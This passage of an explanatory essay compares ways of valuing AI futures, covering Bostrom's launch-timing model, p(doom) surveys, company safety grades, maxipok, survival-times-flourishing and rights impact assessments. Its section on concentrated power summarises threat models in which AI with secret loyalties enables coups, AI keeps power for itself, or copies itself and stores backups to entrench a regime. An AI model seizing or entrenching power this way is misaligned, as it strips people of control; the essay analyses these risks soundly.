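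Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes. They prefer it to arguments based on the value of the far future, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now and so cannot guide a democratic government. Cost-benefit analysis also needs less agreement about ethics, since governments already use it for road safety and pollution.

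However, the price becomes less reliable as the risk grows. At a 50% risk of death, the same multiplication gives $5 million per person, which most people could never pay. The price also covers only death. If a cheap safety plan would put one company in control of the world's AI, the calculation would include the lives saved and the money spent, but not the loss of dispersed power unless someone put a price on that too.

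### Counting years of life

Bostrom's calculation uses life expectancy instead of money as its unit. It applies Jones's rule with 40 years in place of *U*₀ and 1,400 years in place of *U*₁, which gives the 97% limit mentioned at the start. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, Bostrom calculates that the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

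The result also assumes that a year in the distant future counts as much as next year. With the 3% discount rate that Bostrom uses in later models, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 32.6 years today and an expected 40 is worth 18.2, so the break-even risk falls to about 44%.

In his model of delay, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. It is best to wait until another year of research would save less expected life than ordinary deaths that year would take away. The table gives his optimal delays without discounting and the risk, calculated from his formula, at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

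| Yearly cut in risk | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

The last column shows the risk that remains after these modest delays. When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the model's optimal launch date still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards that point and then pausing briefly before deployment.

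Averaging over everyone alive also hides a conflict between them. With the same 10% yearly cut, the formula implies that someone with 10 years left should want to launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to 11%. Bostrom discusses this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. But the same priority could favour delay if the worst off were those who would lose the most years by dying early.

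### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom says he leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit shared Haggstrom's concern about preferences and said that people want things a count of life-years ignores, such as a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences and said he would not defend focusing only on existing people as the correct view, all things considered. He suggested that this view might instead be one caucus in a moral parliament, and that it is useful to work out what that caucus wants.

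This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, though it leaves open how many seats the caucus should have. Another reader objected that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have staked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments care far more about their living citizens than about people in future millennia. That is true of governments, but they can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

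Another objection is that the simple model leaves out outcomes worse than death. It includes only ordinary life, very long life and extinction. One reader argued that if powerful people aligned AI to themselves, everyone else might live in permanent servitude. The model would count a thousand years of servitude as a great success unless the analyst gave those years a lower quality weight. Bostrom's formula includes quality weights, but in every example he gives, life after superintelligence is at least as good as life now.

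Critics also asked why the paper didn't estimate the chance of radical life extension without superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-ageing medicine could justify a much longer delay, because most people alive today could then wait for a safer launch. He models a fall in death rates but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Someone who thought such medicine likely within 20 years could accept the rest of the model and still favour a long delay.

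*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) approaches the choice between delay and danger differently, by setting a ceiling on the risk, which is a limit of the kind discussed earlier.

### What "doom" means

People who work on AI often sum up their outlook with a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Two people who give the same number may be thinking of different events.

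In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38% and about 2%. Both groups' probability of doom was therefore at least four times higher if doom meant the death of a tenth of humanity rather than extinction.

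A year later, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked different groups of AI researchers differently worded questions. One group gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for the human species. Another group considered only cases where this happened because humans could not control AI, and gave a median of 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording affected at least some of the answers. Both surveys predate the AI advances of the past three years, so they are better evidence of how definitions change the answer than of what experts believe now.

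The probability of doom also depends on the time horizon. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 2.4% by 2050 and 7% by 2100. Yet when Grace and colleagues limited the general question to the next 100 years, the median answer was still 5%. The researchers surveyed may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have been expressing a general level of concern that didn't depend on the dates. The mean answer to that question was 14.4%, almost three times the median, so even reporting what a group believes requires choosing how to combine the answers.

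The meaning of a probability of doom also depends on what it is conditional on. Bostrom's risk is conditional on launching superintelligence. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a launch this century and a 20% chance that a launch would kill everyone, their overall probability of doom this century is 10%. Someone else might also say 10% because they expect a launch to be very dangerous but think governments will probably prevent it. It would be a mistake to cite the second person's low number as a reason for governments to relax.

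Even a precise probability of doom doesn't show how many people would survive a disaster. Bostrom notes that his figure could equally be the expected fraction of humanity killed. In his model, a 50% chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of half the population. Jones makes the same assumption and concedes that many people would reject it. If half of humanity survived, there could still be later generations, and some languages, cities and scientific knowledge would remain. But someone might think it worse to cause billions of certain deaths than to take a risk that could turn out well.

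Two futures can also carry the same 10% risk of extinction but offer people very different lives if humanity survives. In one, many organisations control AI and people can change their governments. In the other, one firm controls AI and decides who may work, travel or publish. The probability of extinction alone would not distinguish them. The survey wording might not either, because a dictatorship run by humans might not count as a loss of power for the human species.

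### Grades for AI companies

A single number can also summarise many separate judgements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives nine AI companies an overall grade for safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and graded the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

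On a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1. Because the overall grade is an average, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. If the overall grade were each company's lowest domain grade, none would score above D+.

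A different weighting would hardly change the top of the table. By letter grade, Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind better than Meta. OpenAI has a slight lead on risk assessment that doesn't show in the letter grades, but it could come first only if that domain had a very large weight.

Lower in the ranking, the weights matter more. Converting the published letter grades back into points gives a rough test of their effect. The current harms domain now counts for a sixth of the total. If it counted for more than about 39%, with the other domains sharing the rest equally, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta. If the institute left it out, xAI would rise above both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. In the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.2 points of each other,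 so their order meant little.

The overall grade can also barely change when the domain grades behind it do. Anthropic scored 2.67 in the winter and 2.66 in the summer, but all six of its domain grades changed, with four rising and two falling. The institute had added two indicators to current harms, one on major incidents and one on military use, so part of the change may come from measuring different things.

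Letter grades add their own distortion. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The summer report gives the company a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Which grade is used could change a headline, even though OpenAI's safety practices are the same either way.

The choice of indicators reflects judgements that some readers would reject. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Someone who thinks such a ban would be harmful has no reason to treat a refusal as a failing. The index also doesn't measure the benefits of a company's products, and the institute lists concentration of power among the harms that are hard to quantify. A high grade is therefore a judgement of a company's safety practices, and concluding that the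 world is better off with the company in it would take further argument.

### What a single number leaves out

Judging AI development by one number gives every other dimension a weight of zero, unless the number already includes it. Paced ranks first when all four dimensions count equally, but not when only welfare or only safety counts.

A number can also become less informative once people try to improve it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The broader version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure is useful because it is usually correlated with something people care about, but once rewards depend on the measure, people look for ways to raise it without improving that thing.

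Company grades are open to this problem because it is easier to publish a policy than to follow it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. The institute made the grade harder to manipulate by checking conduct as well as documents, but it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies report about themselves. Life-years would be a risky target too, because a government that cared only about them could put everyone under constant surveillance to prevent accidents.

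Amartya Sen's objection to single measures would apply even if nobody manipulated them. Sen argues that we should judge how people are doing by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Neither income nor satisfaction reliably shows this difference. People who have lived with few freedoms may also lower their hopes and report that they are content. If AI systems made more of people's decisions and people came to like it, measured satisfaction might rise while their capabilities shrank.

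The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this approach into a list of ten central capabilities, including health, practical reason, affiliation with others and control over one's environment. She holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that more of one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. In her view, if Centralised left people unable to take part in political decisions, its safety and prosperity could not compensate for that.

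Sen has declined to fix a list of capabilities. He prefers to leave their choice and weighting to public discussion, and accepts that the result may be only a partial ranking. Nussbaum's list gives clearer guidance, but anyone who uses it has to defend its ten entries and their thresholds. A government that can't bring everyone up to every threshold also has to decide which shortfall to fix first, and the approach doesn't provide weights for making that choice.

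### Why people use one anyway

Converting effects into one unit can expose inconsistency. If a country gives up 4% of its output to address a 0.3% risk of death from a virus, and almost nothing to address an equal or larger risk from AI, the difference needs an explanation. There may be a good one, such as better evidence about the virus or more confidence that the measures would work.

A single number also lets people compare many options quickly, and it can attract attention that a long table would not. Sen had doubts about the Human Development Index, but helped to create it after his friend Mahbub ul Haq argued that only another single number could compete with national income. The company grades serve a similar purpose, since far more people will notice that no company scored above a C+ than would read 37 indicators for nine companies.

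Explicit calculations are also easier to check than general impressions. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of Jones's model examined whether to pause AI development, and Houlden later corrected an error in the code. The corrected version found that a pause was the best choice in some cases. Readers can also use Bostrom's published formula to check his results. For a starting risk of 95% and a 1% yearly cut, the table in the forum version of his paper gives an optimal delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

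Readers can check a model's assumptions as well as its arithmetic if the analyst reports them. Someone who rejects the 1,400-year lifespan can put in 60 years and see the break-even risk fall from 97% to 33%. But Bostrom's model has no term for consent or dispersed power, so readers can't test how much either would change his answer until someone adds it to the model. When an analyst publishes the separate scores beside the total, as the Future of Life Institute does, readers who disagree with the weights can at least try their own.

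## Arguments about the long-term future: survival, flourishing and who holds power

Bostrom's count of life-years can favour an enormous gamble because it includes only people alive today. If we include future generations, and humanity might last for millions of years, extinction would be a far greater loss than a delay in curing disease. *Strong longtermism* is the view that today's most important decisions matter mainly because of their effects on the distant future. Some longtermists judge those decisions only by the chance of avoiding disaster, while others multiply that chance by how good the surviving world would be.

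### Maxipok

Long before his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. He intended the rule for people acting out of impartial concern for everyone, including those not yet born.

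To apply maxipok, one sorts every possible future into OK or not OK, adds up the probabilities of the OK ones for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Welfare, autonomy and the distribution of power matter only in deciding whether a future is OK, and making an OK future better does not affect the choice. The choice therefore depends heavily on which futures count as OK. Bostrom's definition of catastrophe includes a world dictatorship that nobody can ever escape, even if it kills no one. Of the three invented futures, someone following maxipok would choose Centralised, the safest, unless its regime is permanent and bad enough to count as a catastrophe itself.

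*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of how Maxipok can go wrong, in which small terrorist groups have learned to make bioweapons that could kill everyone. The world's states could cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government. But this would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later date. Under Maxipok, the states should still form the government because doing so removes the risk of extinction this century.

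Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with *K* equal to 1 under present arrangements. The change in expected value is

(*P*new − *P*old) × *K*old + *P*new × (*K*new − *K*old) = 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04

Maxipok includes only the first term, the gain of 0.01, and leaves out the larger loss. The result depends on the assumed 5%. Anyone who thinks the lost diversity and freedom are worth less than 1% of the future's value should support the world government, and the formula does not provide a way to estimate that figure.

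Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If every surviving civilisation ended up about equally good, *K* would hardly vary and only *P* would matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls a strong version of this assumption Dichotomy and rejects three arguments for it.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, so a happy and free society in our solar system would already be nearly as good as anything could be. But suffering seems to have no matching limit. A hellish world ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so bad futures could differ enormously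 in how bad they are, and humanity's survival might even have negative expected value. A third argument is that the best uses of resources are over a thousand times better than nearly all others, which makes any future that misses them almost worthless by comparison. Even if that is true, groups with different values may divide up space, and the total value would then depend on how much each group controlled.

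### Survival multiplied by flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell keep Bostrom's probability but multiply it by a second number. They present the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), published by a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very powerful AI. Extinction has a value of 0, and a "best feasible future" has a value of 1. *Surviving*, or *S*, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to fix the value of the future within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. *Flourishing*, or *F*, is the average value of the future if humanity survives both this century and later ones. The expected value of the long-term future is then proportional to

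*S* × *F*

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can now change the chance of surviving later centuries, so this chance multiplies the value of every option equally and does not affect the comparison between them.

Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. One more percentage point of survival raises it to 0.81 × 0.10 = 8.1%, while one more point of flourishing raises it to 0.80 × 0.11 = 8.8%, so a point of flourishing adds eight times as much expected value as a point of survival.

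These figures are close to MacAskill's views in *Better Futures* (2025), which also compares the gains from solving each problem completely. Certain survival would add 2 percentage points to the expected value, and perfect flourishing would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. The table gives both comparisons for a range of estimates.

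| Survival | Flourishing | Value of one point of flourishing, in points of survival | Gain from perfect flourishing, relative to certain survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill concedes that the argument fails for anyone with a very high probability of doom. Under the formula, though, a point of flourishing is worth more than a point of survival whenever *F* is lower than *S*, even if doom is fairly likely. Someone who gives humanity only a 50% chance of surviving, but expects survivors to achieve just 10% of what is possible, should value a point of flourishing five times as much as a point of survival. If surviving societies will probably achieve 90% of what is possible, a point of survival is worth more, even when the risk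 of catastrophe is only 20%.

### What the product assumes

Multiplying the chance of survival by *F*, the average value of a future in which we survive, requires a true zero. MacAskill and Trammell start by measuring the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, so extinction scores zero. They then consider that alien civilisations might otherwise use the same part of space well. If so, an AI that took over and filled that space with worthless structures would leave the universe worse off than extinction would, and the takeover would have a negative value. To count preventing such a takeover as a gain in survival, they suggest setting zero at the takeover's value instead. They also assume that *F* is positive. If the average surviving future were worse than extinction, raising the chance of survival would do harm.

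The ceiling is a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Such a future would be exceptionally lucky but not necessarily perfect.

**A cardinal scale.** The numbers come from comparing gambles. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. This works only if, for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call this "a very substantive assumption" and leave it for later work. If some futures are incomparable or on a par, *F* may have no single value. Suppose reasonable rankings put it anywhere between 5% and 60%. If the chance of survival is 80%, a percentage point of flourishing would then be worth anywhere from 1.3 to 16 percentage points of survival.

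The formula doesn't count anything twice, because *F* covers only worlds that survive. But people who multiply average figures for *S* and *F* can still misjudge the value of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. Average flourishing in the saved future is therefore 1.9%, compared with 10% across both kinds of world, so preventing the catastrophe does about a fifth as much good as someone using the averages would estimate.

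### Why a single flaw might lose most of the value

The case for a low *F* comes from "No Easy Eutopia", an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in the *Better Futures* series. They define a eutopia as a future at least 90% as good as a best feasible one. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace and do almost anything they want without harming others. Such a world could still contain a serious moral error that its inhabitants don't notice. The inhabitants might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give votes to so many digital minds that humans lose control of their own society. They might misunderstand what makes a life go well, ban the most valuable experiences, or let whoever arrived first claim the resources of other stars.

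Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of such factors. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. They compare this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression, which may leave that life far from the best.

They also give a simple statistical model in which each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The expected product of *N* factors is then ½ to the power *N*. With five factors, it is about 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5.

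The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five rose and fell together, the expected product would be one-sixth, more than five times as high. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that reasons carefully about the rights of digital minds may well reason carefully about space too. The result also depends on the number of factors, because splitting one into two independent ones halves the expected value of the future, even if nobody has learned anything new. This resembles splitting a dimension in weighted scoring, except that here a longer list makes every future look worse.

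Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue from the structure of moral views. They call a view *fussy* if it implies that very few likely futures are even half as good as the best, and *easygoing* if it implies that many are. They assume that people try no harder than they do today to reach the best outcome, which separates the question of how many futures are good from the question of whether people will aim for the best one.

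| View of value | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Value has no limit and grows in proportion to resources | Fussy: an ideal society filling one galaxy reaches about one 20-billionth of the best |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Fussy: humanity's share is probably so small that the limit hardly affects it |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, with good and bad things totalled separately | Fussy: if humanity settled every reachable star, using one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things could cost half the value |
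| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, applied after subtracting the bad from the good | Probably easygoing |

They find the easygoing view implausible, partly because it implies that a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could turn a vast future from one no better than extinction into a eutopia. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

Ordinary judgements about risk support the opposite conclusion. If common-sense utopia has a value below 0.5, a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this seems strange, and add that a gamble can have more expected value and still be wrong to take. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions straw polls in which people generally refused a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. A wish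 not to die may explain some of those answers, but someone who trusts them will put *F* much higher than 10% and have less reason to favour flourishing over survival.

### Two routes to concentrated power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a sudden route to concentrated power. People who seize a state have always needed soldiers, officials and other staff to cooperate, and if enough of them refused, the attempt could fail. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove this check. Leaders might make such systems loyal to themselves, developers might build in secret loyalties, or a small group might gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

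In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower way people could lose control. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and participation. As AI replaces more of what people contribute, these institutions have less reason to serve them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less need to please its citizens. Each step may be a sensible response to competition, so this could happen without anyone planning it.

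Either route could cause a catastrophe and so reduce *S*. Someone who uses AI systems to overthrow a government has to trust those systems not to keep power for themselves. People who no longer influence their institutions may be unable to stop those institutions from destroying them.

Either could also reduce *F* by making mistakes permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and during those twenty obtains AI that can keep the regime in power indefinitely. Human guardians of a constitution die or change their minds, but an AI system could copy itself, store backups in many places and check that its goals had not changed. The quality of the future would then depend mainly on what the dictator wanted.

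The same regime can count against either *S* or *F*, depending on how an analyst defines survival. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 2% of the best feasible future, and an 80% chance of a free world worth 11%. Under MacAskill and Trammell's definition, the dictatorship counts as survival, because 2% is well above their threshold. *S* is then 90% and *F* is 10%, so perfect flourishing would achieve 81 times as much as certain survival. If an analyst instead treats the dictatorship as an existential catastrophe worth nothing, *S* is 80%, *F* is 11%, and the ratio falls to 32. Expected value falls only from 9% to 8.8%. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether preventing dictatorship deserves more effort, because that work counts towards flourishing under the first definition and survival under the second.

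### Whether a safe, prosperous and unfree world counts as a failure

Concentrated power may also be bad in itself, even if everybody is safe and comfortable. The product can reflect this only if whoever estimates *F* gives freedom enough weight. The three futures show how much the result depends on that weight. We can treat their invented scores as percentages of the best feasible level and suppose that Centralised is certain to avoid catastrophe.

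| How the surviving world is valued | Fast | Centralised | Centralised wins if Fast's chance of survival is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any OK future counts as 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Welfare only | 0.90 | 0.70 | 78% |
| Average of welfare, autonomy and dispersion | 0.67 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Product of the same three | 0.27 | 0.028 | 10% |

People who value only welfare would choose Centralised if Fast carried a 25% risk of catastrophe. People who judge a future by multiplying its welfare, autonomy and dispersion of power would choose Fast unless its risk of catastrophe was above 90%. Both groups multiply survival by flourishing (*S* × *F*) and may agree on every fact. The second group's formula is probably more extreme than most people's views, since few people who fear concentrated power would accept a 90% risk of extinction to avoid it.

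Another complaint is that the model ignores how a future comes about. It assesses only the result, so a dictator who seized the world and then ruled it perfectly would score close to 1. MacAskill notes that his series does not discuss whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. He also says that producing good outcomes is only one part of morality, so a reader can accept the model and still hold, as Haggstrom does, that nobody may gamble with humanity without its consent. *S* × *F* does not include consent, so that objection has to be applied as a separate limit on the calculation.

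### Whether anyone can improve flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell think their case is most likely to fail on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Even if a point of flourishing is worth eight points of survival, it would be a bad target if it were a hundred times harder to gain. A charity or company can work on survival without anyone's permission, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or paying for research on controlling AI. Rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of other stars need governments to agree, often internationally, and some would go against the interests of people alive today. New fields also take years to become productive, and superintelligence may arrive before then.

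People already have strong reasons to prevent their own deaths. MacAskill and Trammell value a statistical life at $10 million and calculate that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now, so work on flourishing is likely to remain neglected.

Forethought roughly estimates that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than the problem of survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Together, these figures favour flourishing by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that flourishing is at least roughly comparable to survival as a priority, which is sensible caution given that the factor combines three guesses. They add that tractability seldom differs between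 problems by more than a factor of about 100, and that AI safety looked hopeless a decade earlier.

Preventing AI-enabled coups is one of their more practical examples. Many people worry about autocracy, but very few work on this route to it.

### Measuring against the best feasible future

The percentages depend on how good the best feasible future would be, which nobody knows. Suppose astronomers found that humanity could reach far more stars than anyone had thought, making the best feasible future ten times better. If people's expectations about the actual future stayed the same, *F* would fall from 10% to 1%, and a point of flourishing would be worth 80 points of survival instead of 8. But a reform that improved the surviving world by a fixed amount would do as much good as before. Each point of flourishing would represent ten times as much improvement, and would presumably be harder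 to achieve.

Answering readers' questions in 2026, Moorhouse conceded that the framing may have a "missing mood". A future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than humanity has ever known, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. A low *F* is therefore weak evidence that AI development is going badly. People who ask whether it is going badly may want to know whether lives will be better than they are now, rather than how close the future will come to the best possible one.

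Another reader asked why society should aim at a small target that it will probably miss, when it could reliably improve on its current state. He cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Moorhouse replied that he hopes the two aims recommend similar actions in practice, and gave concentration of power as an example of something that looks bad for both. His reply is reassuring about dictatorship but doesn't settle cases like Strong World Government, where a gain in safety requires more central control.

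### Why some still put survival first

Defenders of maxipok replied to *Beyond Existential Risk* that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by whether people make better decisions with it than with another rule. In their view, one imagined world government does not show that maxipok fails this test. Rival states might also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which institutions or values should become permanent. This is a good practical argument, because governments that weight welfare and freedom very differently can still all want to avoid extinction.

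A further reply is that most ways of permanently making the future worse would destroy over 90% of its value, so they would count as existential catastrophes and following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. This may answer many counterexamples to the rule, but it makes the rule's implications depend more on which outcomes count as "OK". Two people could both follow maxipok and disagree about a world government because only one of them thinks the loss of freedom under it would be drastic.

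Some critics doubt that anything short of extinction will have lasting effects. They argue that Stone Age people could not have steered the twenty-first century by choosing better institutions, and perhaps people today cannot steer the distant future either. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that this century would be different if AI could enforce a constitution forever, or if space were divided in a way that nobody could later reverse. It judges such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. If that is wrong, the expected value of the future depends mainly on whether civilisation survives, and a takeover by AI systems might not count as the end of civilisation.

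MacAskill also accepts that some reasons to prevent disaster have nothing to do with the distant future. People have special obligations to those alive now, most of whom do not want to die or lose their families. Someone could therefore agree that more long-term value is at stake in flourishing than in survival and still devote their efforts to survival.

### Keeping good futures open

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, aiming for a particular one would be reckless. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill points out that past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because it gives a government no way to decide whether to speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

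His alternative is *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares society to a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life but can see that a good education will help. Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time.

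With this approach, people can judge a course of AI development by whether it leaves society able to notice and correct its mistakes, instead of ranking complete futures. Autonomy and dispersed power then matter even to someone who doesn't value them for their own sake, because a society that has lost them may be unable to change direction. The approach also works well when one course offers more of every primary good than another, since people with very different ideals could then agree on it.

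It gives less guidance when those goods conflict, as they do in the three invented futures. Someone seeking viatopia might well prefer Paced, but would still have to decide how much abundance to give up to gain safety and keep more choices open. MacAskill calls his list provisional and does not assign weights to the items on it.

The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, which is itself a form of lock-in. A constitution that permanently protected open debate would stop a future dictator from abolishing that debate, but would also stop later generations from adopting a better constitution.

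## How impact assessments combine effects on different rights

A city council deciding whether to buy an AI system needs a more specific test than whether society can still correct its mistakes. Governments and companies use impact assessments for such decisions. An assessor asks, usually before anyone uses the system, how it would affect rights such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair hearing. These rights have no common unit either, so the assessor has to decide whether a benefit to one can make up for harm to another.

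Suppose a city wants to use AI to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud by comparing each claimant's tax, housing and energy records. Most claimants would get their money sooner. But people wrongly flagged could go without payments for months, and the system might flag immigrants more often than others.

### HUDERIA: four judgements and no fixed formula

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written voluntary guidance called HUDERIA for assessing AI systems. Its member governments approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first set of practical materials, COBRA (context-based risk analysis), a year later.

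The city's team would start with COBRA. It describes the system and the people it may affect, then looks for conditions that make harm more likely, such as poor data or past discrimination in benefit checks. Next, it lists the possible harms. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) asks the team to judge four things about each harm and each affected group:

- *Scale*: how serious the harm would be.
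- *Scope*: how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are and how long it would last.
- *Reversibility*: how far those people could return to their earlier situation.
- *Probability*: how likely the harm is.

Scale, scope and reversibility together make up *severity*. If the city wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, it can repay the money later, but it may not be able to return a home the family lost in the meantime.

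Under HUDERIA, the team decides whether and how to combine the four judgements. It may use a formula, a table or written rules, and the guidance suggests that any method should account for both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many. The final plan has a separate entry for each harm. The methodology includes no instruction to add up effects on different rights.

At the end of COBRA, the team decides whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks, guided by "zero questions" such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough and whether the system would affect different groups fairly. The guidance gives no weights for the answers, so whether a benefit to one right offsets harm to another depends on the team's judgement. Two cities could therefore follow HUDERIA, record identical harms and reach opposite verdicts. The team can also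 veto a system as incompatible with human rights.

If the city goes ahead, the team may consult the people affected, examine the harms in more detail and plan a response. It should avoid harms where possible, reduce those it can't avoid, and compensate people only as a last resort. The city should therefore not plan to cut off innocent families and pay them damages afterwards, even if that would be cheaper than improving the system.

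An earlier draft was more mathematical. The Council of Europe had asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for a proposal, and Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2022), in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, suggested this formula for early screening:

severity = gravity of the harm + number of people affected

Both terms are scores, so a high score for the number of people affected could make up for a low score for gravity. Leslie and colleagues did not intend the formula to trade rights against benefits, and wrote that human rights risks cannot be reduced to a quantified cost-benefit analysis. The approved methodology leaves the formula out.

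### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some organisations that use high-risk AI. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe:

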